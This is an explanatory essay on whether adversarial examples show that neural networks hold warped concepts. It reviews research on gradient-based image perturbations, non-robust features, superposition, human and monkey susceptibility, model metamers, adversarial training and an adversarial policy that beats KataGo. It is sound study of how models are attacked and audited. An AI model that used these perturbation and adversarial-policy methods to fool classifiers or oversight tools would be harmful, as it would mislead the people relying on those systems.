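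The J-space's largest limitation for auditing is how much lies outside it. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activations, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers, and the basic method covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary. Finding "trick" in the J-space is a reason to investigate a model, but its absence is poor evidence that the model is honest.

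## Why do adversarial examples suggest that a network's concepts are warped?

Researchers who label a direction "soccer" or "striped" assume that the network has something like the concept the word stands for. The tests described so far measure whether the label fits the activations and whether the activations affect the output, but they mostly don't test this assumption. The best-known reason to doubt it comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a network misclassifies them even though they look unchanged to a person.

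An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) present the most famous one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added what looks like very faint coloured static to a photograph of a panda, and an image network called GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon. They changed each colour value by only 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Random static of that strength would have made little difference, but they had calculated, for every value in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error.

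"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concluded that networks that score very well on ordinary test pictures "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". It compared such a network to a Potemkin village, which looks convincing only from the usual viewpoint.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong concept

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

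1. A person's concept of a dog survives an invisible change to the picture.
2. The network's classification does not survive it.
3. So what the network tracks is not the human concept of a dog, even though the two agree on ordinary pictures.
4. So a human label on the network's internals, such as "dog", may mislead.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. A person's answer can't depend on a change too small to see, though people make related mistakes when they have very little time to look. Attacks also work on nearly every image network trained in the ordinary way.

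Step 3 is contestable. Someone who mistakes a coiled rope for a snake in bad light still has the concept of a snake but has misapplied it. To infer from a network's wrong answer that it has a different concept, one has to rule out that it has the right concept but misapplies it because of faulty processing.

A network can classify ordinary pictures as people do and still have warped concepts. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on one sphere from points on a slightly larger sphere around it. It made no mistakes in 10 million tests. But its learned boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of the ellipsoid's axes were too short or too long to end between the two spheres. The network therefore misclassified some points, but random testing almost never reached them.

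Step 4 is contestable too. An attack changes the network's final answer, but that doesn't show which internal part went wrong. A direction labelled "floppy ears" might respond to floppy ears and nothing else, with the error arising several layers later. And a label that fails only under attack may be good enough for understanding how the network sorts ordinary photographs, though not for certifying how it will behave on inputs that an adversary chooses.

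### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Suppose that the weights have an average size of 0.01. The attacker raises a value by 0.007 wherever its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.007 wherever the weight is negative, so that every change pushes the score the same way. Each one contributes only 0.00007, but together they shift the score by

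$$\epsilon\, m\, n = 0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 10.5$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of each change, $m$ the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. If the score is the log-odds of "gibbon", going from −5 to 5.5 takes the probability from under 1% to over 99%. With random signs most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and their attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were visible in this case, but people could still read the digits. The pattern the attack added didn't look anything like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

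The arithmetic doesn't settle whether step 3 is true. A classifier could put most of its weight on the ears and muzzle, as a person might, and still be vulnerable, because an attacker can exploit the combined effect of small weights on the many remaining pixels.

The linear explanation also doesn't fully describe deep networks. Many of them behave like a patchwork of linear pieces, and the explanation assumes that a picture and its altered copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. The network is therefore unusually non-linear in the direction of the attack. The linear example shows how imperceptible changes can have a large effect, but it doesn't explain what the changes consist of.

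### Training on nothing but wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the static contains real information about the wrong class. Researchers had tended to treat the static as meaningless and the network's response to it as a defect.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

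$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. It truly predicts the label, and a tiny change can reverse it.

To find out whether networks learn such features, they did the following:

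1. Train a network on the original pictures in the usual way.
2. Give each training picture a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule under which every cat, say, gets the target "deer".
3. Alter the picture slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Relabel the picture with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered, relabelled pictures and nothing else.
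6. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which has larger pictures of animals in nine classes. They limited the alterations to an average of roughly 0.009 per colour value for CIFAR-10 and 0.008 for ImageNet, on a scale from 0 to 1. To a person, the new training sets look like pictures with the wrong labels. The new networks nevertheless got these shares of ordinary test pictures right:

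| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 original categories that make up the nine classes are breeds of dog. A network that always answered "dog" could therefore score about 58%, but nothing in either relabelled training set would train the network to favour "dog".

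If the static had only exploited faults peculiar to the original network, it would have contained nothing about real deer for the new network to learn. Under the fixed rule, the new network should then have done worse than guessing, because a network that learned from the visible shapes in the training pictures would have called real cats "deer". To get 43.7%, it must have learned patterns in the static that also occur in ordinary pictures of deer and predict the label there. In the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, Mądry, one of the researchers, describes a version with only two classes. The training set labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat", and the new network still gets 78% of ordinary pictures right.

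Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control that makes this more convincing. They repeated the procedure with static from a network that they had trained to resist attacks. When the training pictures were relabelled by the fixed rule, the new network got only 5.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right and gave 65.5% of them the shifted label. It had learned from the visible content to call cats "deer", for example. So altering and relabelling pictures doesn't produce the effect by itself.

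They also tried to filter out the fragile patterns. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the attack-resistant network had nearly the same activations for both in its last hidden layer. They then trained a network on the adjusted pictures without any special defense against attacks. It got 85.4% of ordinary test pictures right, and 48.2% under a mild attack. A network trained on the original pictures got 4.5% under the same attack. The fragility therefore depends heavily on the data, as well as on how the network learns from it.

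The source of a classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples can be proved in a simplified case, where the two classes are cigar-shaped clouds of points. A short step across a cigar's width matters as much for telling the classes apart as a long step along its length. But the attacker can move a point equally far in every direction. The vulnerability comes from the mismatch between these two measures of distance, and for a given total spread it is smallest when the clouds are round. So "warped" means, fairly exactly, that two pictures can be close together by a person's measure and far apart by the network's.

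### How real are the features?

Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are plain errors. Preetum Nakkiran built attacks that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and a new network trained on these attacks did not learn to classify ordinary pictures. However, he had to add a special requirement to produce them, and ordinary attacks often transfer from one network to another.

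Gabriel Goh found that the random-target version leaks a small amount of information about visible features. That can't explain the fixed-rule result, where the visible features point to the wrong class. Eric Wallace objected that the new network was only copying the old one, which had learned from correct labels and passed on its knowledge through the static added to the images. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that it was copying, but replied that the static could only have passed on knowledge of non-robust features. This seems right, because the test used ordinary pictures that neither network had seen.

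Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness only for networks that learn to predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that this is too narrow, and proposes testing whether the same features remain useful under other kinds of training. A pattern that fails this test would be a shortcut for one kind of task, but an explanation of an image classifier would still have to cover it, because the classifier uses it.

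### "No hope" without changing the training

Mądry's lecture concludes that there is "No hope for interpretability without intervention at training time". He reasons that training rewards only accuracy. A network starts without a concept of a dog, so ears have no special status among the patterns that predict the label. His slides illustrate this by replacing "dog" and "cat" with nonsense words. If the trained network uses patterns that people can't recognise, an explanation in familiar terms will leave them out. Ilyas and colleagues draw the same conclusion in more measured language. Both would therefore build human preferences into training, for example by training networks on correctly labelled adversarial examples.

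This directly challenges mechanistic interpretability, which mostly studies networks that others have already trained. But the experiment doesn't fully support Mądry's conclusion.

Non-robust features are enough to get 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but that figure doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on them. The attack-resistant network still classified 90.8% of ordinary pictures correctly, so robust features carry most of the information needed for the task. An ordinary network also relies on non-robust features, because a strong enough attack reduced its accuracy to zero. We don't know how much of its everyday behaviour those features explain, so an account in human terms might cover nearly all of that behaviour or rather little.

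The fact that people can't see a pattern also doesn't show that they can't understand it. People can't see the ultraviolet markings on flowers, but they photograph them and know what they are for. Researchers eventually understood the network that did modular addition with a Fourier transform, even though nobody would have guessed its method. A non-robust feature refutes Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimism only if it is alien in their sense, meaning that no amount of effort or translation would let people understand it, and the experiment doesn't test that.

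### Artefacts, or things that people miss

In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that the patterns behind adversarial examples might be artefacts, meaning systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. He argued that the debate had overlooked this possibility. Critics had called the patterns noise, and defenders had called them real properties of the data.

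The Doppler effect is his simplest example. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener would wrongly conclude that the horn had changed. But the shift is regular, and anyone who knows its origin can use it to work out the train's speed. An artefact can therefore mislead and still be useful for prediction. Similarly, a network's own processing might produce a pattern that reliably occurs with deer without being a property of deer.

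Or the patterns may be real, but people may be unable to perceive them. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, and a bird's plumage can contain striking contrasts that ordinary human observers can't see. Buckner suggests that networks may do well at problems like protein folding because they pick up complex, spread-out regularities that people can't grasp.

He connects this to an old puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone doesn't explain why scientists study greenness and ignore grueness. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice the categories that helped their ancestors survive. On that view, human concepts have worked well so far, but they are not the only ones that fit the data, and Quine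 expected mature sciences to replace many of them. So a network's concept of a dog isn't necessarily wrong because it differs from ours.

People might learn to detect and name a pattern that is a real regularity, but if the pattern is an artefact, any label that names a property of dogs is false, and a correct explanation has to describe the network's processing. Buckner suggests telling the two apart by triangulation, since a pattern that turns up under many different methods is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Ilyas and colleagues found some evidence of this kind when they trained five types of network on the fixed-rule pictures. The types that learned most from the pictures were also the types that the original attacks fooled most often. But all five were image classifiers trained in much the same way, so they could share an artefact.

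### The rival account: good concepts, crowded storage

Superposition offers a way to accept that attacks succeed while denying that the concepts are strange. If $h$ is a layer's vector of activations, $v_i$ the direction for feature $i$ and $a_i$ how active that feature is, then reading off "dog" gives

$$v_{\text{dog}} \cdot h = a_{\text{dog}} + \sum_{i \neq \text{dog}} a_i\,(v_{\text{dog}} \cdot v_i)$$

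The sum is the interference from features whose directions overlap with "dog", and it stays small on ordinary pictures. But an attacker can slightly activate hundreds of those features so that their interference all pushes the same way. If "dog" overlaps with 500 other features by 0.05 each, and the attack changes each by 0.04, the total is 500 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 1, which could be as much as a real dog contributes. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear classifier, with features in place of pixels.

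On this account, the network's concept of a dog could be much like a person's, and only the way the network stores it would be faulty. The label "dog" would be correct, and step 3 would not follow.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the first support for the idea that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. In a small network trained to compress and rebuild a list of features, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and this vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that the formula used for the attack does not by itself establish superposition as the cause.

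Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They invented a task in which each input number is genuine evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the right answer after each attack. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded. When they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the inputs for that class.

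This is a counterexample to the inference in step 3. The data contain no hidden pattern for the network to learn, and the network answers over 95% of ordinary cases correctly, but an attacker can still make it give wrong answers because of how it stores information.

Another of their results is weaker evidence for their theory than it seems. The attacks closely matched the direction that the theory predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. But in a linear network that direction is the gradient, which the attack follows by design, with or without superposition.

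Stevinson and colleagues also offer a different explanation of why attacks transfer. Two networks can share a weakness because they pack their features in the same way, even if they share no non-robust features. When the inputs varied independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one worked on another. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% worked.

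The case is weaker for networks that classify real pictures. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed an image network's last hidden layer and checked whether attacks disturbed uninvolved classes as the overlap between class directions predicts. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship". With two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89. With ten dimensions it fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded, so overlap between class directions can't be the main reason they worked there. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but the researchers mostly didn't measure it. They say superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but don't claim it is necessary.

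### Can both accounts be right?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) goes further and suggests that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks, Gorton and Lewis found that training against attacks reduced superposition. They couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on versions with different degrees of resistance to attacks. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more resistant versions better. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they can't think of another explanation.

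One reason for caution is that a reconstruction score is weak evidence of whether an autoencoder has found the true features, as Korznikov and colleagues showed. Even if superposition did fall, that may be a side effect of the network learning to ignore fragile patterns. It would then have fewer features to store and need less overlap, as we would expect if Ilyas and colleagues are right.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, shows this in a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. He made 30 of the features strong and 70 weak, using the weak ones to represent non-robust features. Training against attacks made the network drop exactly those 70 at every setting he tried, and superposition fell. This is a crude way to represent non-robust features, because the weak features were thirty times fainter than the strong ones and an attack could easily overwhelm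 them. The network also only had to reconstruct its input, so none of the features predicted a label. But the experiment shows that the two accounts are compatible, so we can't use a fall in superposition to choose between them.

Training a network against attacks doesn't always reduce superposition, either. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network effectively uses. On two-class tasks, training against attacks made the network more resistant and up to doubled the number of features. On ten-class tasks, it cut the number by up to 60%. Narrow networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them. Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the simple claim that superposition causes vulnerability. The results do refute the prediction that resistance always requires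 fewer features, but they are weaker evidence about interference. The measure counts the features in use, not how much they overlap, and a wide layer may have room for more features without more overlap.

Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelling experiment, suggesting that the static contains interfering combinations of useful circuits, so a network trained on it learns something that works on ordinary pictures. They only sketch this idea and did not test it. The new network starts with random weights, so it has no circuits for the static to interfere with. The idea therefore works only if the new network comes to pack its features much as the old one did. The transfer results from Stevinson and colleagues make that plausible, but their data were artificial. For now, the relabelling experiment fits the non-robust account more naturally.

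Casper came to a similar view in his 2023 review of the dispute, where he asked whether each of seven lines of evidence favoured "bugs" or "features". He judged three inconclusive, including the transfer of attacks between networks, since networks trained on the same task might share the same errors. He counted the relabelling experiment as strong evidence for features, and Nakkiran's attacks as proof that some bugs exist. In his summary, he calls adversarial examples "definitively" features, which is a stronger claim than his own tally supports. In the body of the review, he places the truth between the two views, but mostly on the side of features.

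He was sceptical of the superposition account. He argued that the toy result was only a correlation, and that a network with more features might be easier to attack just because the attacker has more features to exploit. He also cited a finding by Huang and colleagues that deep, narrow networks resist attacks better than shallow, wide ones, although narrow layers should need more superposition. A commenter replied that the hypothesis does not imply that deep, narrow networks have more superposition overall. Stevinson and colleagues have since answered the objection about correlation, at least for small artificial networks, by directly changing how much the features overlap.

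Casper concluded that people may still be able to explain networks fully, but probably not in terms of intuitive features. That is more careful than "no hope", and it is a reasonable guess for image classifiers, but it concerns the features inside a network, while most of the evidence concerns the network's final answers. To check a direction labelled "floppy ears", a researcher would have to test whether it responds to invisible patterns in *ordinary* pictures, which would make the label incomplete, or misfires only under attack, which would suggest crowded storage. Stevinson and colleagues could measure overlaps because the directions in a network's last layer correspond to named classes. In earlier layers, a researcher has to find the directions with a probe or a sparse autoencoder, so the result depends on how reliable those tools are.

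## Are people and stronger AI systems fooled in the same way?

The argument that networks have warped concepts depends on the assumption that tiny changes to a picture don't affect people. If people make the same mistakes as networks, those mistakes can't show that a network lacks the human concept, because people have the concept and still make the mistakes.

The kind of mistake matters too. The psychologist Chaz Firestone compares people and machines using an old distinction between competence, which is the knowledge a system has, and performance, which is what it does with that knowledge under particular conditions. Mistaking a coiled rope for a snake in bad light is a failure of performance. Such failures should become rarer when conditions improve, for instance with more time to look, while a gap in competence should remain.

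### Small changes that sway people

For *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered pictures to fool ten image networks at once. They first added a layer to each network that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The alterations changed brightness by up to 32 steps on a 255-step scale. They were visible, but a person with time to look would still call a cat a cat. The researchers showed the pictures to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further processing. People then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

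Any static makes a picture harder to read, so the researchers also tested static that they had flipped upside down before adding it. Flipping keeps the static's strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped static had almost no effect on networks, and people made fewer mistakes with it than with the aligned static. In another test, both of the labels people could choose were wrong. For example, a picture of an aeroplane might be altered towards "dog". People chose the label that the static favoured more than half the time, so it was pushing them towards a particular answer.

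*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design. Aligned static raised the error rate by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points over flipped static. People still made more errors with aligned static when they had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs (13.5% against 8.9%), but such large changes to the images may simply hide parts of the animal.

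They therefore ran further experiments with much smaller changes and no time limit. In one, about 390 people saw two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. The researchers had altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of only 2 steps out of 255, people picked the copy altered towards the category in question 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had played no part in designing the changes picked it 85.3% of the time. Across all the strengths tested, up to 16 steps, people beat guessing by about six percentage points. They also chose differently from the same pair when the question changed from cats to trucks, so they weren't just picking the clearer picture.

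Participants could do the task in this experiment without seeing a cat in a picture of an omelette. When people simply named what was in a single altered picture, they made few mistakes, even at the strongest setting. So people are slightly sensitive to the patterns that mislead networks but normally give them very little weight. On this evidence, people and networks differ only in degree, but the difference is very large.

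The result also bears on Buckner's question of whether these patterns are artefacts of how networks process images, since human vision, a very different system, picks them up too. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. An effect of two percentage points is weak evidence for this, but it suggests that the patterns are real.

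### Can people read images made for machines?

Some adversarial images are abstract shapes or coloured static, rather than altered photographs, that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. The researchers who made a well-known set of these images called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this claim in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed 200 people 48 of the images, each with the network's label and a random alternative, and people chose the network's label 74% of the time. When people had to choose among all 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

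Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the 88% figure is a poor measure of how much people agreed with the network. It counted anyone who matched the network on at least 2 of the 48 images as agreeing, along with half of those who matched it on one. People guessing at random would score about 45%. The average person matched the network on about 10% of the images, where chance is 2%, and none of the 335 people matched it on at least half.

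They then made the alternatives harder to rule out. A network had labelled an image of a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". That is a sensible guess among random labels, but a less obvious one next to "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". For ten such images, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with competing ones, when guessing would give 25%. The network was over 99% confident in its label even with 999 alternatives. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out bad labels, without seeing the object.

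Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal *eLife* published the reviews. Firestone replied that the original study had only set out to refute the word "totally". If someone says that a diet is totally ineffective, it is fair to count how many dieters lost any weight at all. Firestone is right about this, and both analyses show agreement above chance. But someone who wants to put human labels on a network needs to know how strong the agreement is. A researcher who names a dictionary entry based on its top images is in much the same position as the people in these experiments, and may write "volcano" when the entry responds to orange curves.

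The reviewers also asked whether two networks would agree with each other on such images, because if they didn't, human disagreement with a network would prove little. Dujmović and colleagues added an experiment with images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. When people chose between competing labels, they picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance. However, the networks had all learned from the same labelled photographs, so their agreement may partly reflect their shared training.

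### Monkey neurons and human "wormholes"

To compare brains with networks directly, researchers need a common measure of how much a picture has changed. A usual one is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.73. Two ordinary photographs of 224 by 224 pixels are typically about 130 apart.

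Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. An attacker normally uses a network's weights to calculate the best change to an image, but no equivalent is available for a monkey's brain. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict how the sites would respond, designed image changes that fooled it, showed the changed images to the monkey, and used the recordings to improve the predictions. They repeated this over six days.

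The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary image network, but slightly more sensitive than units in networks that had been trained on attacked pictures with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training. The attack relied on imperfect predictions, so the true sensitivity of the sites can only be higher. The neurons already responded to changes of size 1, but people asked to spot those changes were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing.

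One site responded least to dogs, but a change of size 2.5 made it respond to dog pictures as strongly as to the category that normally excited it most. With changes of size 10, the researchers could drive sites to 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for the pictures that normally excited them most. The altered pictures usually didn't look like those pictures. If a neuroscientist had named such a site after the pictures that excite it most, the name would not have predicted its response to very slightly altered pictures.

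This weakens the argument that fragile units imply distorted concepts. Monkeys recognise objects well, so far as anyone knows, with neurons whose responses an attacker can manipulate. Guo and colleagues suggest that either primate recognition is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects the errors of individual neurons by combining many of them. If networks also combine units in this way, we can't infer much about a network's concept of a dog from a single unreliable unit. But an ordinary network's final answers are fragile too, so it can't be correcting the errors well enough.

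Evidence for the first explanation came a year later. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design changes to pictures, then showed people the changed pictures for a fifth of a second. People chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. With changes of size 30, they chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between a tenth and eight tenths of a second made little difference, so short viewing time doesn't explain the errors.

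It is less clear whether people were *fooled*. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the picture, shifts every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, ten times the smallest change that Veerabadran and colleagues used. Guo and colleagues cite work showing that changes above size 20 can fool people simply by pasting in another object. Gaziv and colleagues, however, found that blending in part of a real picture from the target category had no effect at the same size, so their method uses the permitted change very efficiently. But if the method draws a faint bird over a dog, a person who answers "bird" may be correctly reporting what is there.

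Either way, the experiment shows that adversarial training makes a network sensitive to changes that people also notice, though people needed changes about twice as large as the networks did. Human concepts don't have a single sharp boundary for a network to match. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses this shared sensitivity to generate pictures on the border between a network's categories and study where people disagree with one another.

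Researchers can now control neural activity in monkeys more precisely. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) made nearly invisible changes to images, designed to excite a single neural site in a monkey without affecting its neighbours. They tested three monkeys. One site that normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second averaged 514 when the monkey viewed the altered images. The effects were weaker than the network had predicted, and the researchers recorded neural activity without testing what the monkeys saw.

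### The reverse test: model metamers

An adversarial example looks the same to a person and different to a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the opposite: inputs that are the same to a network and different to a person. They borrowed the name from colour science, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical. To make one, they did the following:

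1. Run a natural picture $x$ through the network and record the activations $f(x)$ at one layer.
2. Start with a new picture $x'$ that is pure noise.
3. Adjust $x'$ step by step to minimise $\|f(x') - f(x)\| / \|f(x)\|$, until the activations nearly match.
4. Ask people what $x'$ shows.

In the networks they tested, each layer depends only on the one before, so if two pictures produce matching activations at one layer, they also do so at every later layer, and the network gives the same answer for both. A probe or sparse autoencoder applied to that layer would also give nearly the same reading for both pictures. Metamers therefore test the internal representations that interpretability researchers try to label, while a wrong final answer alone does not.

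Metamers from early layers looked like the original image, but those from the late layers of ten image networks mostly looked like noise, and people sorting them into 16 categories did little better than guessing. Late-layer metamers from two speech-recognition networks produced the same activations as a recorded word, but people heard noise. Late-layer metamers were no easier to recognize when the networks had learned without labels or had been trained to rely less on texture.

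So a late layer can be in its "dog" state when the picture contains nothing that a person would call a dog. The label "dog" leaves out a vast number of inputs that produce the same state. It could still be right for ordinary photographs, because noise of this kind never turns up among them.

Feather and colleagues then showed one network's metamers to other networks, which also mostly failed to recognise them. Across layers and networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. This is evidence against the idea that late-layer metamers rest on real patterns in the data that people cannot see. Other networks trained on the same photographs should have learned such patterns, as they did in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. The metamers seem instead to reflect quirks of a single network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual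 Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this reading. Researchers matched a metamer to several convolutional networks (the older standard design for image recognition) at once, which partly cancelled the quirks and made the result recognisable to people. This did not work with transformers, for reasons that remain unclear.

People may have private quirks of the same sort. Nobody can check, because making a metamer requires access to all of a system's activations. Feather and colleagues think the quirks are avoidable in models, since some changes in training and design reduced them.

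In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They then measured in how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied. For CIFAR-10 pictures, which consist of 3,072 numbers each, an ordinary network's "cats" varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10 to 20. Volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the network accepts exponentially more inputs as cats than people do.

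They argue that this explains adversarial examples, because if "cat" fills nearly the whole space of pictures, then every picture of a dog is close to a "cat". In a simplified model that treats the class as a randomly placed ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random picture to the class falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid goes from few dimensions to all 3,072. The squared distance between two random pictures is 512.

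The explanation may be largely circular. Each sample starts as noise and changes only until the network is confident. If a small change is enough, the samples stay almost as spread out as the original noise, so their measured dimension is close to the maximum. The network's figure may therefore largely restate the fact that small changes are enough. The human figure is also too low, because it comes from photographs and leaves out the drawings and silhouettes that people also recognise as cats.

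### Does training against attacks close the gap?

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

where $L$ measures how wrong the network's answer is for a picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The inner step finds the worst permitted change to each picture. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the network gets the picture right anyway.

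The gradient map of an ordinary network looks like static, but in 2018 Tsipras and colleagues found that the map of an adversarially trained network tends to follow the outlines and parts of the object. To change such a network's answer, an attacker has to change something that people can see, which explains why Gaziv and colleagues could use these networks to change what people reported.

People also recognised metamers significantly more often when they came from adversarially trained networks, according to Feather and colleagues. Training on random static of the same strength didn't have this effect. But late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than natural pictures, and among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more attack-resistant ones didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31, not statistically significant). A developer could therefore make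 a network harder to attack without making its categories any more human. Salvatore and colleagues report something similar for 18 networks. The most resistant ones accepted a narrower range of inputs than the others, but still a far wider range than people do, and only their few narrowest classes produced pictures that began to look right to a person.

The standard contest allows changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10. Networks get nearly 100% of unaltered pictures right. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set a record of 74% under attack, using 300 million artificial training pictures. The team also trained networks of many sizes and extrapolated that accuracy under attack would rise slowly and level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations.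 That is roughly a billion times the computation used for their best network, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and better methods could make it irrelevant, but it suggests that size alone won't solve the problem.

In a small study, people labeled about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, because about a tenth of the pictures no longer looked like their original label. If an attack makes a blurry horse look like a deer, a network that answers "deer" isn't making a mistake, but the contest counts it as one. The fair comparison is therefore between 74% and about 90%. Even this comparison favors people, because the attacks were designed to fool the network, and nobody can compute the worst possible change for a human brain.

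### A superhuman player with a blind spot

Go is a useful test of whether networks are fragile only because they aren't yet good enough at their task. Programs play it far better than any person, and every stone on the board is visible.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat it. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacking program lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late, while a human player can see the danger in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

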